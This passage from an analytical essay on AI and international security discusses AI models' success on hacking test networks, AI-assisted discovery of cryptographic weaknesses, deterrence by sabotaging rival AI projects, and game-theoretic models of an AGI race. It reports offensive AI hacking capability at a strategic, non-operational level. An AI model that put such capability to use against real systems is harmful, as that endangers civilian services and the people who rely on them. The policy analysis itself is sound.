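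The jump from no successes to complete success also exaggerates how suddenly the model's skill improved. If an attack takes 30 steps and a model gets each right 90 percent of the time, it completes the attack in only 4 percent of attempts. At 99 percent per step, it succeeds in 74 percent. Tests with several levels of difficulty show a smaller change. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, which used real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra solved 39 percent of the hard challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 17 percent. Neither solved any in the top tier. But a real break-in also requires every step to succeed, so gradual progress in skill could still produce a sudden military capability.

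OpenAI rates both Astra models "Critical" for hacking, and the institute said its results supported this rating. OpenAI applies the label to a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or that can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets. A model that met the first part of this definition would be a valuable weapon, but not one that could disable everything at once.

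Earlier leads in hacking did not last long. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the AI Security Institute's previous test network, in 3 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then reached a similar level, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The institute attributes such gains partly to general progress in programming and autonomy. If it is right, a rival that catches up in general ability will gain most of the hacking ability too, even without stealing secret methods. The institute also found that open-weight models had narrowed their lag in hacking, which was 6 to 10 months in 2025, but warned that this did not show whether they would reproduce the latest jumps.

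Defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws before anyone attacks, and an attacker cannot exploit a flaw on systems where it has been fixed. The attacker's advantage lasts longest against old equipment that nobody can update and organisations that take months to install fixes. A country that kept a new model secret for six months could therefore do great damage, particularly to civilian services. Whether it could also disable a rival's nuclear command would depend on which systems the rival had isolated, and that cannot be learned from a test on a simulated company.

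### Weaknesses in cryptography

On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models. The companies told the US government first, and they have not named the algorithms or published their methods. They say there is no immediate threat to the public.

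This is the clearest case so far of AI giving a few organisations knowledge that could have great military value. Ding and Dafoe recount how Britain broke German diplomatic codes in the First World War, which led to the leak of the Zimmermann telegram. They call this arguably the most powerful demonstration of electricity's effect on that war. A government that kept a mathematical weakness in encryption secret might be able to read its rivals' messages for years.

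Two companies made similar discoveries within months of each other, so a third might well do the same, and laboratories outside the United States are also doing research. Since the announcement, everyone else also knows that there is something to find.

How long the weaknesses stay useful depends on how quickly people replace the affected systems. Newer "post-quantum" standards, designed to resist quantum computers, rely on different mathematics and do not share the flaws. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to these standards in the first half of 2027. Governments have more to replace. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that an executive order earlier in 2026 brought the deadline for US federal agencies to switch forward from 2035 to 2030. The National Security Agency (NSA) also told operators of national security systems to identify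 equipment they cannot patch, which will remain vulnerable for as long as it stays in service.

Replacing an encryption system does not protect messages that somebody has already copied. The NSA warned that adversaries are collecting encrypted information now to decrypt it later (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). A spy agency with such an archive could exploit a weakness in the old encryption long after everyone had switched to new standards.

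The new standards may also need replacing. In separate research published a few days earlier, Anthropic found weaknesses in the mathematics behind two of them. It found no practical way to break them but said it was "somewhat less confident" in their long-term security. Organisations may have to get used to replacing their cryptography repeatedly, which Otto calls the real measure of readiness.

The episode also showed how hard it is to judge a secret capability from outside. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of conflicting warnings that rattled markets before the US government and the companies coordinated their statements. A rival government would have been worse off than investors, because it could not have known which of its codes were safe or whether American spies were already using the discovery. It would have had good reason to assume the worst.

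### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

A government that fears a rival's AI project might try to stop it before it succeeds. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang argue that this threat could keep the peace by deterring countries from trying to dominate through AI, since each would expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt. They call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

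A rival's sabotage could begin with spying and covert interference in a model's training. If that failed, the rival could launch a cyberattack on data centres or their power supply, and finally a physical attack. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want governments to make these steps clear in advance, to put data centres far from cities and to let rivals see enough of each other's projects to avoid false alarms.

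The threat of sabotaging a rival's AI project resembles nuclear deterrence less than the name suggests. A country can retaliate for a nuclear attack after it happens, but it has to sabotage an AI project before the project succeeds, so it must detect the danger in time. Large data centres are easy to see, but better algorithms are not. In the Kreps and Brundage collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe add that military and civilian AI are often identical, so checking a rival's work would mean looking deep into its military and economic secrets.

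Sabotage also has to delay the leader long enough for a rival to catch up. If the leader is six months ahead and an attack delays it by two, it is still four months ahead and will protect its data centres better next time. A larger attack would do more damage but carry a greater risk of war. Karl Mueller writes in the same collection that victims may struggle to identify who carried out a covert attack, which weakens threats to retaliate. Bombing a data centre would leave much less doubt about who was responsible, but it would mean attacking a nuclear power on its own territory. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a research institute in Washington, warns that AI could also make cyberattacks more useful in war while leaving people less able to calm a crisis.

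*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the rivalry between the United States and China as a game. Their economies grow most if the two countries cooperate, but each country does better by sabotaging the other, whatever the other does. Adding wonder weapons or the option of striking first makes the rivalry less stable. The model supports Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's prediction that rivals would want to sabotage each other. It gives less support to the hope that the threat of sabotage would keep the peace, because in the model the countries carry it out.

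A less dangerous option for a country that is behind is to make sure it could survive whatever the leader builds. It could protect its nuclear command, spread out its forces and keep more submarines at sea. Mueller makes the related point that governments could harden or hide AI facilities so that an attack looked unlikely to succeed. These measures cost a lot and might start an arms race of their own, but they do not depend on spotting the exact moment when a rival's AI becomes dangerous.

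### How belief in a decisive lead can cause a race

Leaders act on what they believe, so belief in a decisive weapon could cause a war even if nobody could build one. Mueller argues that fear of a disarming strike might provoke a preventive attack even if such a strike is technically impossible. Another RAND report, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), shows that such beliefs can also lead to a race to build AGI.

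In the model, two countries each choose to develop AGI carefully or to race. Exactly one gets it first, and each has an even chance if both make the same choice. If only one races, the careful country's chance of being first falls to *x*, which is less than half. The first country receives *A* and the second receives *B*. If either races, both lose *c*, which represents the harm from accidents, misuse and war.

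The table shows one country's expected payoff for two values of *A*, with *B* = 20, *c* = 10 and *x* = 0.2. The numbers are only illustrative.

| This country | Its rival | Payoff if being first is worth 40 | Payoff if being first is worth 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | 30 | 60 |
| Races | Careful | 26 | 74 |
| Careful | Races | 14 | 26 |
| Races | Races | 20 | 50 |

When being first is worth 100, racing is better whatever the rival does. Both countries therefore race and get 50 each, although they would have had 60 each by being careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma. When being first is worth only 40, a country does best by copying its rival, so two careful countries have no reason to change. In general, racing becomes the best choice in every case when

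(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

With these numbers, the change comes when being first is worth about 53.

Suppose that being first is really worth 40, but both governments believe it is worth 100. Both race and end up with 20 each instead of 30. This can happen without anyone building a decisive weapon, and neither government would necessarily discover its mistake, because each would see its rival racing as expected.

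Distrust can cause a race even when both governments know the true value. In the first column, being careful is a country's better choice only if it thinks its rival is at least 60 percent likely to be careful too. Abraham and colleagues therefore emphasise ways for countries to verify each other's actions.

Expecting AGI soon makes cooperation harder. In a second version of the model, the countries choose repeatedly, AGI might arrive in any round, and they earn smaller returns from ordinary AI until it does. Suppose being first is worth 100 points. If AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round, two careful countries will stay careful as long as each earns at least 1.6 points more per round than it would by racing alone. If the chance is 50 percent, that minimum rises to 14 points. Forecasts that AGI will arrive in 2027 could therefore increase the pressure to race even if they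 are wrong.

The model may make racing look somewhat more attractive than it is, because it assumes that one country racing creates all the danger and a second racer adds none. If the second racer lowered each country's payoff by more than 6 points, a country that valued being first at 40 would do better to stay careful even against a racing rival. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They also don't model the second country learning from the first one's mistakes and doing better.

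### Slowing down without losing

Researchers disagree about whether a slower race would be safer. In the Kreps and Brundage collection, Sarah Kreps argues that the period before AGI is the most dangerous, because governments are unsure what their rivals have, and that a faster and more open race might shorten it. Miles Brundage replies that speed is dangerous in itself because competitors neglect safety, as he thinks AI companies already do. Kreps's proposal also depends on openness, and governments that think a decisive weapon is close are unlikely to be open. The companies' secrecy about the cryptographic weaknesses was sensible, but similar secrecy may leave rivals knowing only that a capability exists.

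In a January 2026 essay, Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued that stopping AI development is unrealistic because other companies and countries would carry on. He proposed instead that democracies deny chips and chipmaking equipment to authoritarian countries for a few years. Democracies could then use part of the resulting lead to slow down and build powerful AI more carefully.

The RAND model cannot represent this benefit because it assumes that a single racing rival imposes the full harm on everyone. Suppose instead that only the first AGI is dangerous, and only if its developer raced. Chip controls give the leader an 80 percent chance of beating a racing rival if it is careful, and a 95 percent chance if it races too. When being first is worth 40, the leader's expected payoff is 34 if it is careful and 29 if it races, so Amodei's plan works. When being first is worth 100, the payoffs are 82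 for being careful and 86 for racing. A government that believed the first AGI would be a decisive weapon might therefore refuse to use its lead for safety, even if that lead were large.
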